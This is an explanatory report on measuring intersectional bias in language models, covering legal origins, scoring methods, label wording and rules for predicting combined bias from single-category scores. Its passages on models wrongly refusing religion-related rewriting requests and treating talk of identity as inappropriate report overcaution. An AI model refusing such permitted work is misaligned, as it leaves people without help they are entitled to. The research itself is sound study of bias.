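# Intersectional bias in language models: what single-category measures show about combined gender, religion and disability effects

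## What intersectional bias is and how language models are scored for bias

Intersectional bias in a language model is bias in how the model treats people who belong to several social categories at once, such as a particular gender, religion and disability. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it write stories, answer questions and rank job applicants. Most bias tests for these models vary one category at a time.

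Suppose a tester has a model continue the sentence "A woman walked into the office and" several hundred times, then rates how favorably each passage describes the woman. The tester does the same with "a Hindu person" and "a blind person". The passages about the woman and the Hindu person rate about average, and those about the blind person rate somewhat worse. The tester then tries "a blind Hindu woman". These passages might rate the same as those about a blind person, or far lower. They might also rate the same but be about charity and dependence, for example, while the passages about a blind person were mostly about work. All of these outcomes are consistent with the first three ratings.

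In this report, gender, religion and disability are categories, and words such as "woman", "Hindu" and "blind" are labels. An intersection is a combination of labels from two or more categories that describes one person, such as "a blind Hindu woman". A one-label score is the rating of a prompt with a single label. Anyone who uses only one-label scores assumes, usually without saying so, that they also apply to intersections.

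In these tests, bias means a systematic difference in a model's output when only a label changes. The difference has to be systematic because models choose their words partly at random, so one unpleasant passage proves little. Robertson, Magee and Soldatić (2022), in *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm*, call this a narrow and specific sense of the word. Such a difference is not always unfair, since a model planning a museum visit should give a blind visitor different advice. Testers therefore have to argue separately that a given difference does harm.

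A biased model can harm people through how it portrays them or through what it gives them. *ABLEIST* (2025) studied portrayal in hiring scenarios written by models, including "inspiration porn", which holds up disabled people as inspiring for doing ordinary things. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) studied what models give students, measuring whether a student's described background changed the school grade level of the explanations written for them. The two harms don't always occur together, since a model may describe a disabled applicant in glowing terms and still recommend someone else.

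### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

The idea that checking each category separately can miss discrimination comes from American law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, built the argument on court cases that Black women had brought against their employers. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), decided by a federal district court in Missouri, five Black women argued that the company's seniority system carried forward past discrimination. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job when the company laid people off by seniority during a recession.

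The court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim because General Motors had hired women for years before 1964, although those women were white. It then dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the same employer, although they had said that theirs was not purely a race claim. The court was partly worried that if Black women counted as a class, any combination of protected groups might count as one too.

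A firm that hires white women and Black men but no Black women passes a check on whether it hires women and a check on whether it hires Black people. Comparing hiring rates would work a little better, since the missing Black women would lower the rate for women and the rate for Black people, but neither rate would show that Black women were the group not hired.

Looking only at an intersectional group can leave too few cases to show bias, as Crenshaw illustrates with *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*. The courts refused to let a Black woman represent all women at the company, which left her with statistics on Black women alone. That group was so small that two promotions would have brought it up to the expected number, and the court found her case insufficient. Testers of language models are less limited by this, because they can generate as many passages about a blind Hindu woman as they can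 pay for.

Crenshaw argued that Black women can experience discrimination in several ways. She compared discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where an accident can be caused by cars from one direction or from several at once. Black women's experience is sometimes similar to white women's and sometimes to Black men's. Often the effects of race and sex discrimination combine, and sometimes Black women face discrimination "as Black women", which is not the sum of the two. Writers who cite her article only for this last possibility overstate her claim, because she did not hold that discrimination against Black women always differs from the sum of race and sex discrimination.

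### Three claims about intersections

Later work contains at least three different claims under the one word, and they lead to different expectations about what a model will write.

The most familiar account of intersectional bias is that harms accumulate, so that each disadvantaged label makes the output worse. *Compounding Disadvantage* tested this by adding gender, income, caste and disability in turn to the description of a student who asks GPT-4o-mini for help, and concluded that disadvantage stacks. Disability lowered the level of explanations by 1.06 grades for students from India's Scheduled Tribes, but by only 0.54 grades for students from the Scheduled Castes, less than the 0.74 for students in the general category. These figures are compatible with stacking because they measure only the drop from adding disability, not the level each group ends up with, but they show that the same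 label can affect some groups more than others.

*ABLEIST* found a similar pattern in how models portray people. Once a scenario mentioned disability, adding the labels "woman" or "Dalit" (a member of the castes once called untouchable) raised a set of harm scores by 10 to 51% on average, compared with 6% for "man" or "Brahmin". The 6% rise suggests that part of any increase comes simply from adding another label. Single-label scores are enough to predict the combined harm if the separate harms add up, but not if the combined harm is greater than their sum, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

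*Stereotyping, prejudice, and discrimination at the intersection of race and gender* (Hudson, Myer and Berney, 2024) reviews the theory of gendered prejudice, which holds that the men of a subordinate group are the main targets of hostility toward that group. This conflicts with the idea that disadvantages accumulate. In one experiment on snap decisions to shoot, White participants showed a bias toward shooting Black men but not Black women. Hudson and colleagues caution that most of this evidence comes from male-centered settings. Still, a model trained on human writing could have learned the same pattern, in which case "a Muslim woman" would score better than "a Muslim man", regardless of the effect of the label "woman" on its own.

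An intersectional group may also have an emergent stereotype, which includes traits that are not part of the stereotypes of its component groups. For *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2013), Ghavami and Peplau had students list attributes of ethnic groups, of men and women, and of combinations of the two. According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *2.2 Sexism and Stereotypes*, the students described Middle Eastern women as quiet, family oriented and housewives, but listed none of these attributes for Middle Eastern people in general or for Middle Eastern men. (To count as emergent, a trait must also be missing from the list for women in general, and "quiet" might well be on that list.) In a model's output, an emergent stereotype would appear as different words, occupations and plots, possibly with no change in how favorable the text is, so a tester who records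 one number per passage will miss it.

Purdie-Vaughns and Eibach (2008) proposed that people at intersections get overlooked, which they called "intersectional invisibility". In their account, people picture the typical Black person as a man and the typical woman as White, so a Black woman is seen as typical of neither group. Ghavami and Peplau's lists of stereotypes fit this idea. According to *Intersecting race and gender stereotypes* (Phills, Williams and colleagues, 2017), 12 of the 15 most common stereotypes of Black people also appeared among the top 15 for Black men, but only 5 appeared among the top 15 for Black women.

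Phills and colleagues' own evidence is weaker. Among 45 White British students, stereotypes of Black men were more negative than those of White men, with no such gap between Black and White women. But stereotypes of Black men and Black women were associated about equally with prejudice against Black people, with coefficients of .37 and .34. Hudson and colleagues describe newer studies in which the typical Asian person appears to be a woman and Asian men go unnoticed, so the typical member of a group is not always male. Invisibility is not always harmful either, since some studies find that Black women face less punishment than White women or Black men for assertive leadership.

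To test a model for invisibility, a tester has to leave labels out of the prompt. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) point out that most research states an identity in the prompt, and that studies of open-ended prompts, which leave identity unstated, are lacking. With such prompts, a tester can count how often the model makes a blind person a woman when the prompt doesn't specify gender, or makes a woman blind when it doesn't mention disability. Invisibility would also make one-label scores hard to interpret. If a model treats "a Muslim person" as a man unless told otherwise, the score for that phrase is largely a score for Muslim men.

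### Four kinds of score

In every test, a scorer (a tool, model or person) turns output into a number. Commonly used scores fall into four kinds.

The oldest is vector association. Language models represent words as vectors, long lists of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. A tester takes the vector for a label and computes its average similarity to a set of pleasant words minus its average similarity to a set of unpleasant ones:

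association(label) = mean similarity to pleasant words − mean similarity to unpleasant words

Bias is then the difference between the values for two labels, such as "woman" and "man". The method takes little compute and finds many of the same attitudes that psychologists find in people. In older systems, each word has one fixed vector but a phrase such as "blind Hindu woman" has none, so the tester must construct one, for instance by averaging the vectors of its words. An association between vectors also does not show what a model will write or decide.

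To produce sentiment scores, a second program, called a sentiment classifier, rates each passage the model has written from negative to positive, and the tester compares averages. In Robertson, Magee and Soldatić's tests of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the scale ran from 0 to 1, and the model counted as biased if, for example, passages from prompts with "Muslim" scored substantially lower or higher than those with "Hindu", "Jewish" or no religion. Regard is a related score that rates how a passage makes the person look instead of its overall tone. A story about a much-loved woman's funeral is sad, but it shows high regard for her. Robertson and colleagues warn that a sentiment classifier is itself a language model and may bring biases of its own. Sentiment scores can also miss harm in text about disability. For example, text that calls a blind woman an inspiration for holding a job will probably score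 as positive, though *ABLEIST* counts it as harm.

Some tests measure bias by a model's accuracy on questions whose right answers are fixed in advance, so no classifier has to judge tone. Each item in the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) contains a short story about two people and a question such as which of them was stealing. In half of the items, the story does not contain enough information to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that keeps naming the person from one group shows bias. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) used BBQ's combined items on six recent models and found that outcomes could remain uneven across intersections even where the measured disparities between subgroups were low. Those items pair race with gender or with socioeconomic status, so they do not cover religion or disability. A good score is also weak evidence that the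 same model would write unbiased stories when given an open-ended prompt.

Scoring a model's decisions comes closest to measuring what people receive. The tester gives the model a job application, a loan request or a dilemma, changes only the labels, and compares the outcomes. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports a net bias in decisions for combinations of gender with "Asian", "Black", "Hispanic", "Muslim" or "White". For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was −18.0 percentage points for Muslim men, −3.4 for Muslim women and −3.5 for non-binary Muslims. The average for everyone labelled "Muslim" was −8.3, which is far from all three. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures lie within four points of one another, so how much information averaging loses depends on the model. Some spread would arise by chance when a test divides its results among fifteen combinations. The test also treats "Muslim" as an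 alternative to "Black", so it has no category for Black Muslim women.

### Whether counting subgroups misses intersectionality

Many scholars of intersectionality would object that none of these scores measures it. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 AI fairness papers that cite the literature on intersectionality and checked each against six themes of that literature, including power, social context and social justice. Most of the papers reduced intersectionality to fairness metrics over demographic subgroups, and those that mentioned power mostly meant power within the process of building AI systems. Hudson and colleagues similarly criticize psychologists who treat intersectionality as a statistical interaction and overlook history. Ulnicane (2024) analyzed four prominent reports on intersectionality in AI and found that they also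 call for attention to culture and power, not just numbers.

In the General Motors case, the plaintiffs lost their jobs under a seniority rule that looked neutral but harmed them because of whom the company had refused to hire years before. A test that swaps "Black woman" for "white man" in a prompt holds all such history constant. A model could treat the two identically on this test and still recommend layoffs by seniority.

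For *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) had models write stories in Swedish and English, then analyzed them with mixed methods, including close reading. The stories often defaulted to dominant identities, and some models' safety features treated talk of identity as inappropriate. Such a refusal could score as neutral on sentiment, even though the model has written nothing about the person. Because the patterns differed by model and language, Devinney and colleagues conclude that methods for finding bias have to be adapted to each.

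Measurement is partial but still necessary. Ovalle and colleagues state that they do not reject subgroup fairness, and Robertson and colleagues call their own result "intersectional" only in a narrow, technical sense. The plaintiffs in Missouri also relied on a count, which showed that General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. The count did not explain why, but it identified a subgroup to investigate, which the court wrongly refused to consider. However, counting can locate harm only in the combinations that researchers test, and they have tested race and gender far more often than religion or disability.

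## Choosing the words that stand for gender, religion and disability

A tester has to choose words to describe a blind Hindu woman before a model can write about her. In *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues (2021) built prompts from slots for disability, religion and gender, which gave phrases such as "An autistic Muslim man" and "An atheist woman with OCD". A label's length, its position and its frequency in the training text can each change a score for reasons that have little to do with the category. So can a second meaning, which labels often have.

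### Disability

A general label such as "disabled" covers the whole category but does not specify a condition. If the model mostly writes about wheelchair users in response, the score is poor evidence about how it treats autistic people. *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models* (Li, Kamaraj and colleagues, 2024) criticizes an earlier test that used only "with disability" and "without disability", and instead uses 41 specific labels, from "blind" to "with social anxiety disorder".

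A tester who uses specific labels has to decide what counts as a disability. Li and colleagues include Alzheimer's disease and substance use disorders. *I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) puts dementia and alcoholism under "characteristics", together with military service and number of children. Many later tests use this paper's list of labels, HolisticBias. Specific labels also introduce their own topics. When Magee and colleagues sorted the words in passages about "A Jewish woman with quadriplegia" into topics, most of the topics were medical, which may by itself lower the sentiment score.

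Some disability labels are also used in other senses. Software features can be "disabled", and people can be "blind to the evidence". Models can often tell these senses apart from context, but Magee and colleagues caution that models do so less reliably with metaphors. They also argue that bias measurements should include such metaphors, because using "blind" or "deaf" pejoratively is a form of prejudice. That argument is reasonable for phrases like "deaf to reason", but it doesn't apply to the technical use of "disabled".

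There is also a choice between identity-first wording ("disabled person") and person-first wording ("person with a disability"). The American Psychological Association and other professional bodies recommend the person-first form, which is meant to reduce stigma, but many disabled people dislike it. In *Should I Say “Disabled People” or “People with Disabilities”?*, Sharif, McCall and Bolante (2022) surveyed 519 disabled people, of whom 49% preferred identity-first wording, 33% preferred person-first and 18% had no preference.

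The preference for identity-first or person-first wording depends heavily on the disability. People with cognitive disabilities preferred identity-first wording by 71% to 16%, while people with mobility disabilities preferred person-first wording by 46% to 39%. About half of the respondents had visual disabilities, so a different mix of people would have changed the overall figure. Survey results differ even for a single condition. *Social media shaping autism perception and identity* cites one study in which 87% of autistic adults preferred identity-first wording and a Dutch study in which 68% preferred person-first wording.

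Person-first wording ("woman with a disability") and identity-first wording ("disabled woman") probably come from different kinds of text, which complicates a test that compares them. Magee and colleagues suggest that authors who follow terminology guidelines use person-first wording more, which would make it more common in formal writing. *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?* cites a finding by Gernsbacher that writers use person-first wording more often for more stigmatized traits. A gap between the two forms may therefore reflect the source text rather than a different view of disabled women. When Magee and colleagues compared the forms in the smallest GPT-2 model, person-first wording scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

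More seriously, tests often vary the form of the label along with the condition. Li and colleagues chose person-first labels because people generally consider them less biased, but kept "blind" and "deaf" because those words are so common. If blind people then score lower than people with epilepsy, the difference could come from the condition or the form. Testing both forms for every condition would separate these effects. Spilfogel, Teunissen and Kamenetsky (2026), in *Person-First or Identity-First*, did this with human readers, using pairs such as "An anxious person stirs a pot" and "A person who is anxious stirs a pot". The form did not significantly affect how central readers thought the trait was to the person, though models may react differently.

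### Religion

Magee and colleagues used five religions (Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish and Muslim) plus "atheist". HolisticBias has 39 terms for religion, including branches such as Sunni, Shia, Hasidic and Lutheran. A broad label hides differences between branches, but narrower labels are rarer in text, so a model may have learned little about them.

All of these labels name a follower of a religion. A tester could instead mention a practice ("who fasts during Ramadan"), an affiliation ("who attends the local mosque") or dress ("who wears a hijab"). Mentioning a practice leaves out people who belong to a religion mainly through family. Dress is something a stranger would notice, but a hijab also marks its wearer as a woman, so the tester can't vary religion and gender separately.

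Religious labels also overlap with ethnicity and nationality. "Jewish" names both a religion and a people, and many Jews are not religious. "Muslim" and "Hindu" name only religions, but English-language text associates them with particular places. In Magee and colleagues' topics, Israel and Jerusalem appeared for the prompt with "Jewish", and Saudi Arabia appeared for "A blind Muslim man", although few of the world's Muslims are Saudi. A low score for "Muslim" may therefore partly reflect associations with "Arab". Stating the nationality helps with "Muslim" and "Hindu", since "an Indian Muslim woman" and "an Indian Hindu woman" differ only in religion, but it does not help with "Jewish" because ancestry is part of the word's meaning.

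In India, caste labels can also signal religion. "Brahmin" strongly suggests that a person is Hindu, whereas a Dalit may be Hindu, Buddhist, Christian or Sikh. *ABLEIST* compared these two labels without stating a religion, so religion could explain part of any difference between them.

### Gender and the word "person"

The simplest set of gender terms is "man" and "woman", which leaves out non-binary people. Magee and colleagues added "transgender person", but this overlaps with the other two terms because many transgender people are men or women. Li and colleagues used a better set: "man", "woman", "non-binary person", "transgender man" and "transgender woman", although the last two are longer than "man" and "woman".

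A tester can leave religion unstated by leaving its slot empty. English still needs a noun, so the null label for gender is usually "person", but that word is not neutral. If it stood for an unspecified man or woman, its score should fall between the scores for "man" and "woman". In Magee and colleagues' results, "person" averaged 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, above both "woman" at 0.26 and "man" at 0.22. "Transgender person" averaged 0.31, so the word "person" may itself raise scores, perhaps because it is common in formal writing.

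*Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) favors neutral nouns because translations into gendered languages, such as the Romance languages, tend to turn them into stereotypes. Testers would do better to report the score for "person" alongside those for other labels than to subtract it as a baseline.

### Explicit labels and indirect cues

Few job applicants write "I am a blind Hindu woman". Their applications are more likely to suggest gender, religion or disability indirectly, through a name, a membership or a mention of software. These cues are more realistic than explicit statements but harder to interpret.

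| Cue | What it can isolate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label ("a Hindu woman") | One stated value in each category | The category from the effect of mentioning it at all |
| Name ("Lakshmi") | How the model treats a realistic bundle of traits | Gender, religion, ethnicity, age and class |
| Membership ("treasurer of the Hindu Students Association") | Affiliation with a group | Affiliation from leadership experience |
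| Assistive technology ("uses a screen reader") | A practical need, probably due to blindness or low vision | Blindness from other reasons for using the software, such as dyslexia |

Some unintended differences between applicants are easy to remove. A tester can compare the treasurer of the Hindu Students Association with the treasurer of a chess club, so that both have held a leadership role. Names can signal religion or gender, but not disability. *ABLEIST* stated disability, gender and caste outright and gave its candidates unisex names, Kiran in India and Jay in the United States, so that the name would not also signal gender.

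Explicit and indirect cues may also give different results because developers train models to be careful with sensitive topics. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on requests to rewrite hate speech in harmless words. All nine wrongly refused more often than average when the text concerned religion, with ratios from 1.15 to 1.81, while the ratio for body type stayed close to 1. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) describes overcompensation, in which a model overcorrects for negative bias and portrays disabled people as unrealistically virtuous.

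A mention of a screen reader may not trigger this trained caution, even if the model associates the software with blindness. The same model could then praise "a blind applicant" and rank the applicant with the screen reader lower. This is a prediction, since both findings concern groups named explicitly. The model might also fail to infer the disability, in which case the test would find no bias for that reason alone. Asking the model in a separate conversation what it infers about the applicant would help rule that out.

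### How combinations multiply

Magee and colleagues had 7 values for religion, 4 for gender and 10 for disability, counting the null label in each:

7 × 4 × 10 = 280 prompts

Of the 280 prompts, 162 state all three categories, 99 state two, 18 state one, and 1 is just "A person". Eight models each generated 100 passages per prompt, for a total of 224,000.

Studies that use more labels usually collect fewer passages for each. Li and colleagues crossed 41 disabilities with 5 genders and 4 social classes and placed each of the 820 combinations in two prompts, one asking for a self-description and one for a story. Each model therefore wrote only two texts about, for example, a blind lower-class woman, which is far too few to judge a single intersection, although large groups of prompts can still be compared.

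Another way to reduce computation is to use fewer sentence templates. HolisticBias has 26, and *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) picked one at random for each label. But two labels may then score differently only because one was placed in "I love..." and the other in "I hate...". Using the same three or four templates for every label would avoid this with little extra computation.

### Confounds in the wording and how to remove them

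Length is the most awkward confound, because a prompt that combines labels is almost always longer than one with a single label. In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, longer prompts scored slightly higher whatever they were about. In one comparison, Smith and colleagues kept only labels with the same number of tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads. This works for comparing "Hindu" with "Muslim" but not for comparing "a Hindu woman" with "a blind Hindu woman".

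A placebo label is a word with no social meaning that fills the slot where an identity label would otherwise go. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used "standing" in place of "Black" or "White", and on average it changed scores much less than "Black" did. But the word has to suit the category. "Standing" is a reasonable placebo for race but a bad one for disability, where "visiting" might work better, because "a standing woman who uses a wheelchair" is close to a contradiction.

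Rare labels are harder to deal with, because a combination can never be more common than its parts. Smith and colleagues found that the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 mostly gave confused replies to labels that were rare in its training data. The exceptions included "pan", "ace" and "poly", which are common words with other meanings. A cool or puzzled reply to "a Zoroastrian woman with aphasia" may therefore reflect the rarity of the words rather than hostility, although the woman gets a worse answer either way. HolisticBias includes eight supposed nonsense terms, such as "blicket" and "tulver", as a baseline for unfamiliar words, but two of them, "doff" and "tannin", are real English words.

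Word order matters because a model continues a text from its last words. "A blind Hindu woman" ends with the gender label, while "A Hindu woman with schizophrenia" ends with the disability. Rewording the first phrase as "a Hindu woman who is blind" and comparing the scores shows whether the order affects them.

Changing the rest of the prompt can matter even more. When Magee and colleagues put "Once upon a time" in front of their prompts to the smallest GPT-2 model, the average score rose from 0.26 to 0.41 and "man" went from the lowest-scoring gender label to the highest. "Muslim" remained the lowest-scoring religion and "Buddhist" the highest. Magee and colleagues call biases that persist through such changes "strong" and the others "weak". By that standard, a ranking from a single template is poor evidence about the model.

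Crossing every label with every other also produces descriptions of people who could not exist. Zhang and colleagues reject combinations such as "child female employee". They used GPT-5.2 to filter the items, then had experts check a tenth of those that remained, and 93.5% of that sample passed. But a model that rates "a blind photographer" as implausible might remove the cases that would reveal its bias.

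### HolisticBias

To avoid relying only on their own ideas for labels, Smith and colleagues added related words suggested by software to the terms they had brainstormed. They then invited over two dozen people, including experts on disability language and members of Black, Latinx, Asian American and LGBTQ+ communities, to add to the list and criticize it. The final list has 594 terms in 13 groups, which yield about 460,000 prompts when combined with 30 nouns and 26 templates.

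The reviewers marked terms such as "wheelchair-bound" and "handicapped" as dispreferred. Smith and colleagues kept these terms because people still type them and they still appear in training data. They left out outright slurs. The list marks which terms community experts reviewed, and none of the religion terms is marked. It is also limited to American English.

In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) put the terms into templates written to measure regard, producing 214,460 prompts such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as". *Multilingual Holistic Bias* selected 118 terms for translation. In *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to more languages and acknowledged that their dataset inherits the original's missing terms and combinations.

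Other researchers use only a small part of the list. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) compares only male with female and white with Black, and *RobustDebias* (2026) evaluates gender, race and religion but not disability.

HolisticBias contains some intersections because it combines each term with gendered nouns. It has prompts about a blind grandmother and a Hindu grandmother, but none about a blind Hindu grandmother. Smith and colleagues suggest pairing terms as a future extension. The 594 terms would make about 176,000 pairs before adding nouns and templates.

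## Predicting combined bias from single-category scores

Nobody is likely to test all 176,000 pairs of HolisticBias terms, so it matters how well scores for single labels predict scores for combinations. A prediction needs a rule for combining single scores, and different rules can lead to opposite findings from the same data. A tester who claims that a model is "more biased" against blind Hindu applicants therefore needs to specify what score would count as no extra bias.

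### Four prediction rules

Suppose a model screens job applications, and a tester submits the same application many times with different labels. Suppose the model selects 40% of the applications with no label, 20% of those that say the applicant is blind, 20% of those that say the applicant is Hindu, and 10% of those that say both.

The additive rule subtracts a fixed number of percentage points for each label. Each label alone lowers the rate from 40% to 20%, so the rule predicts 0% for the two together. The multiplicative rule multiplies the rate by a fixed factor for each label, here one half, and predicts 10%. The worst-category rule predicts the lower of the two single-label rates, and the mean rule predicts their average. Both give 20% here, but if the rate for Hindu applicants were 30%, the worst-category prediction would stay at 20% and the mean prediction would rise to 25%.

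| Rule | Calculation | Predicted rate | The observed 10% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 40 − 20 − 20 | 0% | 10 points better |
| Multiplicative | 40 × ½ × ½ | 10% | as predicted |
| Worst single category | lower of 20 and 20 | 20% | 10 points worse |
| Mean of single categories | (20 + 20) / 2 | 20% | 10 points worse |

Each rule fits a different idea of how the decision works. A points system that deducts a penalty for each label would be additive. Two separate screening stages, each of which removes half of the applicants with one of the labels, would be multiplicative. The worst-category rule fits a model in which one label determines the outcome and the other has no effect. The mean rule is harder to justify, because it predicts only half of the combined effect that the additive rule does. However, it roughly describes tests that represent "blind Hindu" by averaging the vectors of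 the two words. The individual words largely determine the result of such a test, so it can't detect anything specific to the combination.

Magee and colleagues suggest that combined bias could be additive, multiplicative or set by the worst single category, but they doubt that language models follow any of these patterns consistently. Their main test uses the worst-category rule, counting an intersection as worse only if it scores below each of its single categories. Harms that add up can pass this test, so a positive result does not show that the combination has an effect of its own. Zhang and colleagues compare each question about one identity with a version that adds another identity. They implicitly predict that the added identity changes nothing, so a change could come entirely from the effect that identity has by itself.

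The choice of rule should depend on the question. The worst-category rule is useful for checking how far off a reader would be in assuming that single-category rates also apply to the combination. For example, someone who reads that the model selects 20% of blind applicants and 20% of Hindu applicants might expect it to select about 20% of blind Hindu applicants, and would be wrong by a factor of two. The additive and multiplicative rules are for the narrower question of whether the combination has an effect that the two labels do not already explain.

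### The additive formula and its inputs

For three categories, the additive prediction is usually written like this:

predicted score = overall mean + (average for "blind" − overall mean) + (average for "Hindu" − overall mean) + (average for "woman" − overall mean)

interaction = observed score − predicted score

The averages here are category averages. The category average for "blind" is the mean score of all prompts that contain the word, including prompts that also contain other labels. The hiring example instead started from the rate for prompts with no label and used one-label scores, which come from prompts with only one label.

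Category averages give a different interaction from the same data. Each label's category average is 15% (the mean of 20% and 10%), which is 7.5 points below the 22.5% mean of the four selection rates. The prediction for the pair is 22.5 − 7.5 − 7.5 = 7.5%, so the interaction is +2.5 points, a quarter of the +10 calculated from one-label scores. The ratio is the same in every two-by-two test because the category-average formula spreads the discrepancy over all four cells. A reported interaction is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says which scores were used to calculate it.

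Category averages also depend on which other labels the tester included. In Magee and colleagues' design, nine out of ten prompts with "woman" also mention a disability, so the category average for "woman" is mostly a score for disabled women. Ordinary single-category tests use prompts such as "a woman", so one-label scores are the right ones for checking whether those tests predict intersectional bias. Category averages are less noisy, though, because they are based on many more passages.

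When a prompt has three labels, the interaction in this formula combines the effects of each pair with any effect of all three together. "A blind Hindu woman" may score below its prediction only because "a Hindu woman" already scores below its own. To find out whether the full combination adds anything, the tester also has to predict its score from the scores of its pairs.

### Why the scale matters

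The additive and multiplicative rules disagree whenever both labels have an effect. Call the score with no label p, and the changes that the two labels bring a and b. The predictions are then:

additive: p + a + b

multiplicative: p × (p + a)/p × (p + b)/p = p + a + b + ab/p

The additive and multiplicative predictions differ by ab/p, which is zero only if a or b is zero. In the hiring example, the difference is (−20 × −20)/40 = 10 points. So if both labels have an effect, the tester will find an interaction on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both.

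The additive and multiplicative scales can show interactions in opposite directions. *Interaction 2023* (2023), a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which a risk is 2% with neither of two factors, 5% and 7% with one, and 12% with both. The combined risk is higher than the additive prediction of 10% but lower than the multiplicative prediction of 17.5%. The slides recommend reporting both scales.

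The additive and multiplicative rules give closer predictions when effects are small relative to the starting score. If either label alone lowers a sentiment score from 0.30 to 0.27, the additive rule predicts 0.24 for both labels together and the multiplicative rule predicts 0.243. The choice of rule matters much more for selection rates, which can halve.

Both rules can also predict impossible percentages. The multiplicative rule gives different answers depending on whether the tester counts selections or rejections. In the hiring example, the model rejects 60% of applicants with no label and 80% of those with either label alone, so the rule predicts that it will reject 107% of applicants with both. The additive rule gives the same answer either way, but it can predict rates below zero. In the example, it predicts that the model will select exactly 0% of applicants with both labels, so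 no result could have shown these applicants doing worse than predicted.

Log-odds avoid both problems. The odds of selection are the number selected divided by the number rejected, and a log-odds model assumes that each label multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. With no label the odds are 40/60, or 0.667. With one label they are 20/80, or 0.25, so the factor is 0.375. The predicted odds for the pair are 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.094, a selection rate of about 8.6%. The observed rate of 10% is slightly higher. Logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes/no outcomes such as whether a text gives someone a particular occupation, uses log-odds.

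None of these scales is correct in general. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2018) weighs arguments for the additive and multiplicative scales. The additive scale translates directly into numbers of people, which is what matters for harm. Testers can avoid much of the problem by choosing a scale before they see the results and publishing the rate for every cell, so that readers can apply another scale.

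### Fairness gerrymandering

A model's average acceptance rates can be equal across gender and across race even when it rejects everyone in one combined group, such as Black women. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, accepts all the Black men and all the white women and rejects everyone else, so it accepts half of each gender and half of each race.

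| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Checking gender and race separately shows no difference on either, even though the rate for each combination of the two is 0% or 100%. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. The additive formula predicts 50% for every combination, so each interaction is plus or minus 50 points.

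Race and gender averages can completely hide a combined bias only if acceptance rates follow an unusual pattern. With four groups of equal size, all the averages can match only if Black women and white men have the same acceptance rate. If a model rejected only Black women, the averages for women and for Black people would both fall, as in the General Motors case.

Dilution is a more realistic danger. In a test with seven values for religion and four for gender, the category average for "blind" covers 28 prompts. If the model selected 40% of applicants for 27 of those prompts and no blind Hindu women, the average for "blind" would fall by only 1.4 points. Kearns and colleagues also report that standard machine-learning methods produced hidden subgroup violations on real data from 1,994 American communities, with 18 protected attributes, mostly related to race.

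They propose to limit unfairness for a large collection of subgroups at once. For every subgroup, the following product must stay below a chosen threshold:

(subgroup's share of the population) × (gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate)

The weighting by size is needed because nobody can accurately measure the rate of a tiny group. The collection of subgroups must also be limited, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of exactly the people it got wrong, and that group is defined after the fact and is uninformative.

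Kearns and colleagues also proved that finding a fairness violation can be computationally intractable in the worst case when there are too many subgroups to check one by one. In practice, common learning methods often find violations anyway. The difficulty matters less for tests with a few hundred prompts, because a tester can list all the combinations.

### What fairness at intersections guarantees

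Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object to weighting groups by size because it understates unfairness to minorities. In their example, a model gives a good outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, the weighted measure is 0.175. If it is 1% of the population, the measure falls to about 0.007, although the model treats its members just as badly. The objection is convincing. For language models, the weights would also be arbitrary, since the tester decides how many prompts each group gets.

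Their alternative, differential fairness, compares every pair of intersections directly. A system has differential fairness ε if, for every outcome and every two intersections i and j:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome for i) / P(outcome for j) ≤ e^ε

An ε of 0 means that all intersections have the same chances. In the hiring example, applicants with no label are four times as likely to be selected as those with both, so ε is ln 4, or about 1.39. The 80% rule, an American guideline, treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of discrimination. That threshold corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes later work that extends the measure to error rates.

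Foulds and colleagues prove that a system's ε for any single category is no higher than its ε for intersections. For example, the rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for all the groups of women, so it can't lie outside their range. But a low ε for each single category doesn't guarantee a low ε for intersections, as the gerrymandering example shows.

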